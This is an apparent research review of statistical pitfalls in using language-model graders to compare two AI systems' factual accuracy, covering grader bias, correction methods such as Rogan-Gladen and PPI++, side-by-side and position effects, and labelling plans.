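A researcher who wants to test whether subtraction removes grader bias has to know the true difference between two systems as well as the measured one. Fiedler used multiple-choice questions, where the chosen letter shows whether an answer is correct. In five of eight comparisons, the grader scored the less accurate model higher.

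### Two models of known accuracy

Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions in four subjects, choosing these models because they were about equally accurate. Two closed-book graders, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B, graded each response separately. They saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer letter or an answer key. Each grader had to work through the problem itself, then state whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

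The table gives the results in percentage points. Each bias is the judged accuracy minus the true one.

| Subject | Grader | Bias for Gemma 3 | Bias for Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3's true lead | Gemma 3's measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +3.8 | +8.7 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | −2.8 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | −6.7 | +10.8 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
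| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | −9.9 | +6.4 | +4.8 | −11.5 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +38.9 | +39.0 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +14.6 | +21.1 | +2.6 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +8.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +9.3 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | −14.9 | −14.9 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

In mathematics and biology, the 95% intervals around the measured leads also excluded zero, so an auditor would have reported that Qwen 2.5 was significantly better. Only two of the eight intervals contained the true lead.

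Subtraction helped when the grader misjudged both models in the same direction by similar amounts. In law, Mistral Large overrated each model by 39 points, and almost all of this error cancelled. Fiedler attributes the accuracy of that result to luck, and the error rates support this. J was 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.18 for Qwen 2.5. At these values, a grader with the same error rates for both models would have shrunk Gemma 3's lead from 2.6 points to about 0.4. Mistral Large also seems to have accepted more of Gemma 3's wrong answers than of Qwen's, which pushed the measured lead back up.

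Subtracting one model's score from the other's increased the error when the grader's biases toward the two models had opposite signs. In biology, both graders underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen 2.5, so the measured difference between the models was off by 16 to 18 points, more than either model's own score.

This happened because J differed between the two models. Mistral Large accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so J was 0.09. At those rates, Gemma 3 would score 65% if it were always wrong and 75% if it were always right. The grader accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers and about 60% of its wrong ones, so J was 0.38 and possible scores ranged from about 60% to 99%. Gemma 3 was right on 77% of the questions and Qwen 2.5 on 72%, but Qwen's wider range gave it a much higher score. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53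 for Qwen 2.5.

Most of this gap comes from correct answers that the graders rejected. Both graders accepted the same share of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, 74.6%, which suggests the cause is in Gemma 3's responses rather than in one grader's false belief. Its explanations may have been too thin to support the letter it chose. The graders assessed reasoning, while the true accuracy counts only letters, so some of their apparent errors may have been fair criticism of weak reasoning behind a lucky answer. A factuality audit with short answers would not have this problem, and its errors could be smaller. Favouritism towards a related model is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma 3 in three of the four subjects.

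The true leads were also small. An error of 17 points reverses a lead of 5 but not one of 30.

### Correcting the lead with labelled answers

Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions in each subject as a labelled sample (239 in biology and 430 in mathematics) and used it to test several corrections. These are the results with Mistral Large as the grader, again in percentage points and with 95% intervals:

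| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
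| PPI++, twice as many labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

The shared Rogan-Gladen correction applies the grader's error rates on Qwen 2.5's answers to both models. A developer that has already labelled its current model's answers might do this to avoid paying for labels on a new one. In a comparison, the correction divides the measured lead by Qwen's J, which changed the lead in biology from −12.7 to −33.0.

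An auditor who first checks whether J differs between the models can still miss the problem. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5, and the interval around that difference included zero. The shared correction still produced a significant lead for the wrong model. Fiedler therefore treats a small, non-significant difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels.

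Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes this bias but can make the estimates too noisy. In biology, Gemma 3's J was so close to zero that its corrected accuracy could be almost anything, and the interval for the lead ran from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that decides how much weight the grader deserves. It estimates each system's accuracy from that system's own labels:

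corrected accuracy = accuracy on labelled answers + λ × (judged accuracy on unlabelled answers − judged accuracy on labelled answers)

If the grader accepts a larger share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones, the labelled questions were probably harder than average, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ sets the size of this adjustment. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader and uses only the labels. PPI++ picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a nearly useless grader gets little weight and does little to worsen the estimate. By Fiedler's approximation, the best λ for Mistral Large's biology answers is about 0.08 when Gemma 3 is the grader and 0.54 when Qwen 2.5 is.

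The PPI++ estimates for biology had the right sign but overstated the lead. The four estimates, from two graders and two amounts of labelling, ranged from +13.3 to +14.9 points, while the true lead was 4.8. Three of the four intervals missed it. An unlucky draw of labelled questions would explain this. With λ near zero, the estimate for Gemma 3 is nearly the same as its accuracy on the labelled questions, which was about 81%, compared with 77% on the rest. All four estimates used labels from the same third of the questions, so their agreement does not confirm the result.

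In the other three subjects, all twelve PPI++ intervals contained both the true lead and zero. PPI++ avoided the false conclusions that the uncorrected marks led to, but its intervals were too wide to tell which model was better. Even with twice as many labels, they extended about 4 to 6 points in each direction.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran a similar test on AI agents that repair software, where running the program's own tests shows whether a repair worked. Li compared 20 pairs of related configurations, most of them an older and a newer model, on 250 software issues and had three language models grade the repairs. Correcting the new version's score with the grader's error rates on the old version, the shared correction that also failed for Fiedler, raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Graders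 also accepted more of the failed repairs when a more capable agent had written them, even on the same tasks. If the same is true of factual answers, audits will tend to overrate a new version relative to its predecessor.

In a second test, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as customer service agents, and an automatic check of the database showed whether they had carried out the request properly. One of four graders reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the automatic check did not measure. The habit may have deserved criticism, but the grader was measuring something other than task success.

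Li also shows that a grader can reverse a lead even if it treats the two systems the same on every question. Suppose A alone is right on 60 questions about obscure facts, where J is 0.3, and B alone is right on 40 questions about familiar ones, where J is 0.7. On average, the marks give A a net gain of 0.3 × 60 = 18 questions and B a net gain of 0.7 × 40 = 28. A is actually 20 questions ahead, but the audit puts it 10 behind. The measured difference depends on how well the grader judges the questions on which the systems differ, and its average J over the whole audit can be a poor guide to that.

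The grader's marks also save few labels when the auditor labels both systems' answers to the same questions. In simulated audits with 80 labelled tasks, they narrowed the interval by only 5%, which makes each label worth about 1.1 labels without the grader. Li derives a formula that helps explain the small saving. If the grader has the same error rates for both systems and its errors and their scores vary equally, then

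extra value for a difference = extra value for one accuracy × (1 − r) / (1 − e)

Here r is the correlation between the two systems' successes on the same questions, and e is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. Suppose the grader makes each label worth 1.5 labels for estimating one system's accuracy. If r is 0.6 and e is zero, each label is worth only 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 labels for estimating the difference between the systems. The gain is smaller because similar systems succeed on mostly the same questions, which leaves few real differences for the grader to detect.

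### A grader that is accurate overall

Crayton also tested the warning that a grader's overall accuracy does not validate a comparison, comparing prompts instead of systems. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists and then received a follow-up message. A neutral version asked the model to reconsider, and a second version expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It used fixed rules and passed unclear cases to the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

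As measured by the scorer, the confident message raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. When Mistral Large 3 graded the same 300 matched cases, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. It was also 2.3 points with a second model, MiniMax M3, as the grader.

The scorer had done well in a separate check on 288 responses, pooled across six prompts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that deserved the flag (87%) with the share of unsupported claims that it caught (97%), was 0.916. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another. With only 20 to 38 harmless responses per prompt, the differences were not statistically significant, but the samples were also too small to rule out large differences. The check also did not include the confident message behind the 9.3-point result.

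The scorer's results were more reliable in two other comparisons. A message that also insisted that the subject existed raised unsupported claims over the neutral message by 11.3 points with the scorer and 7.0 with Mistral Large 3. In the comparison with a message that told the model to assume the subject existed, the difference was −16.3 points with the scorer and −16.7 with Mistral Large 3. The scorer's difference had the correct sign in all three comparisons.

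The trusted marks in this study also come from language models, so they do not establish the true effect. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3 disagreed on 4.75% of the responses, and changing 7 of the 600 marks in the first comparison would eliminate the remaining 2.3 points. The study shows more firmly that replacing one plausible grader with another removed three quarters of a measured difference.

Crayton also tried the Rogan-Gladen correction on the 11.3-point difference, with 48 labelled responses for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Marking all the matched cases directly was much more informative.

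An auditor with human marks for both systems can use a single statistical model to test whether the grader treats the systems unequally. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regression that predicts each mark from who graded the answer, which system wrote it and the interaction between the two. The interaction term estimates the grader bias that remains after subtracting one system's score from the other's. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it doesn't show how common such bias is.

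### Grading both answers at once

All of these comparisons rest on separate marks. A grader might do better if it saw both answers, because the contrast could draw its attention to a mistake. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested this on pairs of responses that people had already compared. In one set, one response followed the instructions and the other looked attractive but did not. The other set, MT-Bench, contained ordinary chatbot responses. For separate grading, the researchers counted the response with the higher score as the grader's choice. The table shows how often the choice matched the human one:

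| Grader | Deceptive pairs, separate | Deceptive pairs, side by side | Ordinary pairs, separate | Ordinary pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Side-by-side grading was better for ordinary pairs and worse for deceptive ones. Part of its advantage on ordinary pairs may come from the scoring scale, since separate scores can tie even when people see a difference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that side-by-side grading agreed more closely with experts on questions with definite answers.

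Jeong and colleagues then read 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts on the deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the grader had correctly described the flaw in the worse response but chose it anyway, giving too much weight to its surface appeal. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini analyse each response alone before comparing the two, its accuracy on deceptive pairs rose from 68.0% to 78.1%, matching its accuracy in separate grading. All the models tested are now old, and the strongest of them, GPT-4o, lost only two points by grading side by side.

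Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, changed the style of a response while trying to keep its content the same. They took the response that a grader had ranked lower and had a language model rewrite it to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to preserve any factual errors. The rewritten response won in about 35% of cases in side-by-side grading, compared with 9% in separate grading. The graders were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so position does not explain the gap.

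The graders also recognised ties far more often when they scored responses separately. When two responses followed every instruction equally well, the four graders gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared responses side by side, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes the same mismatch in two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of responses differed by 0.19 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. It still picked winners when it compared them, and the winner often changed when it repeated the comparison.

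These studies mostly concern instructions and general quality. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested side-by-side grading of right and wrong answers to exam questions, without an answer key. They used translations of MMLU into 14 languages and sometimes paired an English answer with one in another language. A grader that is right more often when the correct answer is the English one favours English regardless of the facts. Most of the seven graders did this when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the question's language.

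A grader who sees both answers can therefore still favour one system for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If an auditor compares an assistant that answers in Portuguese with one that answers in English, a grader's preference for one language favours the same system on every question.

### The order of the answers

The standard check for order effects in side-by-side grading is a swap test. The grader compares the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time, and should choose the same answer both times.

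Graders often fail this test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order within 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot responses, reports an average inconsistency rate of 31% for eight graders, with none below 24%.

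An inconsistent verdict can come from position bias, or from random variation when the grader cannot tell which answer is better, which adds noise but favours neither system. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that one position wins. Across 21 graders, this ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If an auditor always put system A in the position that Qwen 3 8B favours, A would win about 69% of comparisons against an equally good system.

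Newer graders seem to have less of this preference, though some still have it. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compares summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's choice of summary changed on 908 pairs when the order was swapped. It chose the second position both times on 794 of those pairs and the first position both times on only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such pairs and leaned only slightly towards the second position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in the 2026 language model graders it tested, but found it in every "typed decision model", a kind of grader that returns a probability for each permitted verdict, like the two that Rao and Callison-Burch studied.

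Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the advantage of position, since each answer appears once in each place. It does not reveal which answer is better in the pairs that position decides. Suppose position alone decides 40% of the pairs, and system A wins 70% of the others. Averaging gives each system half of the pairs that position decides, so A's overall win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. A's advantage over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12.

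### Whether graders compare better than they score

Some researchers prefer comparisons because a grader may rank answers well even if its scores mean little by themselves. Sood (2026) makes this case in *From Scores to Signs*, using public data in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had scored 480 chatbot responses. Scores from the stronger GPT-5 served as the trusted ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39, partly because GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the responses the same score, 0.85 out of 1.

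Sood then formed every possible pair of these responses and checked whether the difference between GPT-4.1-nano's two scores had the same sign as the difference between GPT-5's. Excluding pairs that either model scored equally, the signs matched 73.6% of the time. This tests separate grading, because GPT-4.1-nano graded each response on its own. Unlike in a paired audit, most of the pairs combine responses to different questions.

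The 73.6% can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.39 because the two figures are on different scales. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 would imply the right order for about 63% of pairs. The 73.6% leaves out ties, and when Sood counts each zero difference as half right, the result is 64%. Leaving out the ties therefore accounts for most of the apparent improvement. The real scores do not follow a bell curve, so the match between 63% and 64% is only approximate, but it suggests that the differences contain much the same information as the scores.

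A smaller test is closer to an audit. It compares a base system with three others on the same questions, 49 pairs in all. GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores in 23 of them and ranked 22 of the other 26 correctly, or 84.6%. Most of this success comes from one deliberately unhelpful system:

| System compared with the base system | Pairs with unequal scores | Correctly ranked | Base system's measured lead | Base system's lead according to GPT-5 |
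|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful system | 18 | 18 | +0.543 | +0.645 |
| Same model with a different prompt | 6 | 4 | +0.007 | −0.087 |
| Near-copy of the base system | 2 | 0 | −0.018 | +0.004 |

For the unhelpful system, subtraction gave the right sign and a lead about 16% too small. For the two close competitors, it gave the wrong sign both times, though with only 14 and 15 pairs this could easily be chance. Fiedler's study also found the sign unreliable when the systems were close, which is when an auditor most needs a grader to separate them. The auditor can at least treat many ties as a warning that the grader cannot do so.

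### Why a win rate cannot replace a difference in accuracy

Side-by-side grading produces a win rate, the share of questions on which the grader prefers system A to system B. If the grader judged only factual accuracy and made no mistakes, an auditor could convert the win rate into a difference in accuracy. Suppose A alone is right on 130 of 1,000 questions, B alone is right on 70, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 800. A's accuracy is then 6 percentage points higher than B's. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is (130 + 400) / 1,000 = 53%, which is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy.

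The conversion fails if the grader rarely declares a tie. It then has to pick a winner on 800 questions where the two systems are equally accurate, and it may choose based on style. If it picks A on 60% of them, A's win rate is 61%, which an auditor would convert into a lead of 22 points. If it picks B on 60% of them, A's win rate is 45%, and B appears better even though it is less accurate. Picking B on 54% of the 800 questions is enough to reverse the result.

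The same preference for B's style does less harm in separate grading, where it affects the difference only if it is strong enough to change whether the grader accepts an answer. A clearly correct answer from A still gets its point, even if B's answer is much more pleasant to read. Adding easy questions that both systems get right brings the difference in accuracy closer to zero in separate grading, but in side-by-side grading it gives graders more questions to decide by style.

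A factuality audit therefore needs to mark each answer separately. When two answers conflict, an auditor could also have the grader compare them side by side, in both orders, to get the benefit of contrast, but this would not correct errors in the grader's knowledge. A grader that has learned the legend about the Orsund Bridge would pick "Tessen" over "Holt" in either order.

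## Designs that test for shared errors with outside evidence

To find a shared falsehood, an auditor needs evidence from outside the grader. If the grader accepts "Tessen" from A and rejects "Holt" from B, its marks are the same whichever man designed the Orsund Bridge, so they can't show which answer is correct. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* uses a result from information theory to show that no grader, however capable, can recover a distinction that its input does not carry.

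### Why the marks are not enough

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a version of this for length bias, the preference for longer and more elaborate answers. They use a standard model of side-by-side grading, in which the log-odds that the grader picks the first answer are

quality of first − quality of second + c × (length of first − length of second) + position effect

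Here c measures how strongly the grader favours length. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one with log-odds of 1, the answers may be equally good and c may be 1, or the elaborate answer may be better by 1 and c may be 0. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine c. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every value of c they tried fitted equally well, even when they had 26 times as many comparisons. The position effect can be determined, because the grader sees the same pair in both orders.

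Software that fits this model still returns a value for c, but only by assuming that true quality is unrelated to length. The model then treats any apparent quality that correlates with length as bias. Where the researchers had made length irrelevant to quality, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B identified from 50% to 82%. In simulations, the correction began to make results worse once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share of the best ones found from 52% to 43%.

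The same assumption would be badly wrong for factual errors, where what matters is whether an answer matches the grader's belief. In the earlier example of a grader that is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, the correlation between being correct and matching the grader's belief is 0.65 for A's answers and 0.68 for B's. Both are above the point at which correcting for length began to do harm, though the comparison is loose because that point comes from a different model. Of the 720 answers from A that match the grader's belief, 600 are correct, so an auditor who marked systems down for agreeing with the grader would mostly penalise correct answers.

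One of two solutions Xu and colleagues propose is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But the trials reused only 60 sets of answers, and zero failures in 60 is consistent with a failure rate as high as 6%. The rule was also conservative. With 40 trusted comparisons, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length really was irrelevant. Hossain and colleagues similarly used a small trusted set to choose between majority voting and methods that discount graders with correlated errors. On each of eight factuality data sets, this procedure selected majority voting.

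A trusted sample also works for factual errors, but Xu and colleagues allow a stronger model to supply the labels, and that model may have learned the same false story.

Their other solution is to write each answer twice, once tersely and once elaborately. Both versions have the same quality, so the grader's preference between them measures c directly. With 40 answers in two versions each, the log-likelihood varied by 172.7 units across values of c, whereas it had been completely flat before. A factuality auditor can use this method to test whether a difference in style explains A's lead. The method cannot show that the legend is false, because both versions of an answer that names Tessen give the same name. The auditor would have to compare "Tessen" with another wrong name, which requires knowing that both are wrong.

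### Facts newer than the grader's training data

When a fact changes after the grader's training data ends, the auditor can predict that the grader will probably still believe the old answer. The auditor collects such facts, such as new office holders and amended laws, and records the old and new answers with a dated source for each. Systems A and B then answer questions about these facts. Suppose A gives the new answer to 60 of 100 questions and the old one to 30, while B gives the new answer to 40 and the old one to 50. A grader that accepts only the old answers would score B 20 points above A, although A's correct score is 20 points higher than B's.

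Model graders have trouble with recent facts. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 and 49% of claims from 2025 onwards. The two groups contained different claims, so some of the drop may be because the later claims were harder.

The questions should ask for a name or a figure rather than a yes or no. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on about 40% of questions about amended German statutes, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so a model could be right by luck.

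This test detects only outdated beliefs. A grader may mark answers about the new mayor correctly and still believe the legend about Tessen. The test also favours whichever system has newer training data, which is a real advantage but may have little bearing on the rest of the audit. Questions about completely new facts avoid the problem of outdated beliefs because they have no earlier answer, but a closed-book grader's marks are then close to guesses.

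### Planted falsehoods

An auditor can also plant errors and count how many the grader misses. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) falsified claims that Wikipedia supports, making 300 false versions by changing a number and 300 by changing a name. Three small open models judged them without a source. If the models' errors were unrelated, the chance that all three accept the same falsehood would be the product of their separate acceptance rates. For example, three graders that each accept 20% of falsehoods would all accept the same one 0.8% of the time. The observed rate was 3.13 times the product for changed numbers and 18.13 times for changed names. The correlations between the graders' errors were similar in both cases (0.40 and 0.37), so the larger ratio for names probably reflects a very small product rather than a stronger tendency to err together.

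When the same graders had a trusted source for each claim, the three never all accepted the same falsehood. Zhou and Lin describe this as a best case. When the sources came from an automatic search, the graders accepted fewer falsehoods than they did without sources, but also fewer true claims.

In a paired audit, the auditor can plant the same error in both systems' answers. If A and B both correctly say that the Orsund Bridge opened in 1931, the auditor changes the year to 1934 in each answer and leaves the rest alone. If the grader catches the change more often in B's answers, it has different error rates for the two systems, probably because of differences in their writing. This test doesn't show whether A repeats more of the falsehoods the grader accepts than B does, because that depends on the errors each system makes on its own.

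Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of methods for detecting false statements by models, warns that results on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions in documents but 6 of 12 plausible statements with reversed meanings. Those samples are too small to establish a difference.

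*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found a much larger contrast using detectors that compare texts by similarity of meaning, not model graders. At settings meant to catch 95% of errors, the detectors raised no false alarms when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, but they flagged every correct answer on a set called HaluEval. The paper treats the HaluEval errors as real, but *Mycelium* classes the set as synthetic because a model generated its false answers. The contrast is therefore between crude and subtle errors, and even the subtle ones may differ from the errors an assistant makes when it hasn't been asked for false answers.

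The planted items may also be broken. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had a model write false answers in Turkish and tested whether graders could tell them from correct ones. GLM 5.2 picked the correct answer 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test set. The gap came from a setting meant for the graders, which had also cut the Turkish false answers to about two words. Ballı had found the same gap with 50 items and with 500, and had developed a detailed explanation for it, before reading the false answers. Of these, 81% began with a truncated pleasantry such as "of course", and 12% were identical to the correct answer. After Ballı fixed the setting, GLM 5.2 picked the correct answer every time.

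Mechanical edits are easier to check because a program can compare each planted item with the original. Ballı took 50 sentences containing numbers, left 20 unchanged to simulate a fault, and caught all 20 this way. But the comparison shows only that the text changed, not that it became false. For example, if "the ferry carried more than 40,000 passengers" is true, it remains true when the number is changed to 30,000.

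For items that a model has written, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything. To find at least one faulty item with probability C when a share p of the items is faulty, the auditor has to read at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 99%, this gives a sample of 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading twenty items will therefore reveal a fault like Ballı's but may miss one that affects only a few items.

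### Control questions that nobody has published

A model cannot have learned a falsehood from a question that has never been public. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses such questions to study a related problem, whether a model scores higher on a public test because it saw the questions in training. The model answers each question in its public wording and in two new wordings that keep the facts and the answer the same. If it gets the public version and one of the two rewrites right, its gap on that question is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model's public-form advantage is its average gap over all questions.

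A rewrite may be harder than the original for ordinary reasons, so part of this advantage may have nothing to do with training. To estimate that part, Opoku and Banahene wrote a private bank of control questions and reworded those in the same way. They then assume that the ordinary gap on the public test differs from the gap on the control bank by no more than some amount ρ. The advantage that comes from exposure lies between

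lower end of the public gap − upper end of the control gap − ρ

and

upper end of the public gap − lower end of the control gap + ρ

If the interval for the public gap is 2 to 10 points, the interval for the control gap is −3 to 5 points, and ρ is 2 points, then exposure accounts for between −5 and 15 points. Because ρ cannot be estimated from the data, auditors report results for several values so that readers can see how large it must be to change the conclusion.

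Opoku and Banahene found no clear advantage in five open models on 200 arithmetic and 200 science questions. However, their rule for claiming an advantage detected a simulated ten-point one in only 5% of arithmetic audits and 11% of science audits, mainly because the control banks were small (60 and 40 questions). They recommend a bank at least as large as the audit sample.

They also deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the arithmetic questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen rewrites, relative to questions left out of the training. Comparing wordings therefore misses an estimated 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). Rewording should help even less against a shared falsehood, because a grader that has learned the legend as fact will accept "Tessen" however the auditor phrases the question.

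The control bank is more promising for a factuality audit. The auditor could write a private document about an invented company, give it to both systems, ask them questions about it and have the grader mark the answers. The auditor knows the right answers, and neither the grader nor the systems can have learned a falsehood about the company, so any unequal treatment of the two systems must have another cause, such as a preference for A's style. Subtracting this error from the error on a labelled sample of real questions would give an estimate of the error due to shared falsehoods. Opoku and Banahene did not test this use, and ρ would have to be set generously, because a grader that knows nothing about the company may rely on style more than one that has a firm belief about the bridge.

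### Checking answers against primary sources

The most direct test is for a person to look up the answer, but the result depends on the source. Someone who checks the Orsund question in a guidebook or the first few search results will find Tessen and repeat the grader's mistake. The labels are independent of the grader only if they come from something like the town archive. Bad sources also mislead model graders. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, adding a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

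Careful people also miss errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long, model-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering real sentences to imitate model errors, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification, and verified each alteration by hand.

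The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden tests. Four in five of these claims were unsupported, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. Even if the specialists misjudged all the supported claims, they would still have missed about a quarter of the unsupported ones. Checking a research claim can take hours, and looking up when a bridge opened is far easier, so an auditor of short answers can expect better accuracy. Hidden tests are still worth including because they measure how many errors the checkers miss.

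Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which models challenged the existing labels and the specialists judged the evidence on both sides. People seem to be better at settling a dispute than at finding an error unaided. But the specialists reviewed a label only when a model disagreed with it, so they would have missed any error that the label and the model shared.

### A labelling plan for 1,000 pairs

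The same gap appears if an auditor checks only the questions on which the grader's marks for A and B differ. In the earlier audit of 1,000 pairs of answers, the grader marks both systems right on 650, only A on 130, only B on 70 and neither on 150. The measured lead of 6 points comes entirely from the 200 disagreements, but checking only those would miss every falsehood that the grader accepts from both systems. Zhou and Lin make the same objection to panels of graders that send only their disagreements for checking.

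Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare two tests. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a third test of 86 disputed results, which agreed with the new test 55 times and with the established one 31 times. The researchers did not use the third test to change any results, partly because they had run it only where the first two disagreed.

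The auditor should also check a random sample of the pairs on which the marks agree. If 8 of 100 sampled "both right" pairs prove wrong for both systems, the estimate for all 650 such pairs is about 52 shared errors, with a 95% interval from about 23 to 99. Counting them would leave A's lead unchanged but lower each system's accuracy by 5.2 points. If the checkers miss a quarter of the false answers, the true number in the sample is probably nearer 11 than 8.

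Finding no errors in a sample of 100 pairs would not rule out errors in the rest. If 3% of the 650 "both right" pairs (about 20) were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

It also helps to find out why the models agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 science questions. The researchers read all six and concluded that two were not genuine shared errors. The other four came from a convention or rule of thumb the models shared, such as reporting an enthalpy of formation per mole.

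A's lead changes when the grader is wrong about only one of the two answers. This can happen in any of the four groups. The following table gives invented results for an auditor who checks all the disagreements and a random sample of the other pairs:

| Grader's marks | Pairs | Checked | Both prove right | Only A proves right | Only B proves right | A's lead, scaled to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
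| A right, B right | 650 | 100 | 86 | 2 | 4 | −13 |
| A right, B wrong | 130 | 130 | 16 | 84 | 14 | +70 |
| A wrong, B right | 70 | 70 | 12 | 5 | 46 | −41 |
| A wrong, B wrong | 150 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −9 |
| All | 1,000 | 350 | 117 | 93 | 69 | +7 |

In the first row, A's net result is −2 in 100 checked pairs, which scales to −13 in 650. The four groups together give A a lead of 7 questions, or 0.7 points, compared with the grader's 6 points. Checking only the disagreements would have given a lead of 70 − 41 = 29 questions, or 2.9 points.

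The weighting matters because the auditor checked every disagreement but only some of the other pairs. Without weighting, the estimate of A's lead would be (93 − 69) / 350 = 6.9 points, which is worse than the grader's figure.

The uncertainty comes from the two groups that the auditor only sampled. Opoku and Banahene give the standard formula for a sample drawn from several groups:

variance = sum over groups of W² × (1 − f) × s² / n

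W is the group's share of all pairs, f is the fraction of the group that the auditor checked, s² is the variance within the group of A's result minus B's, and n is the number checked. A fully checked group adds no sampling error, because f is 1. Here the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead on these 1,000 questions runs from −2.4 to 3.8. If the questions are a sample from a larger set, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the interval runs from −3.5 to 4.9.

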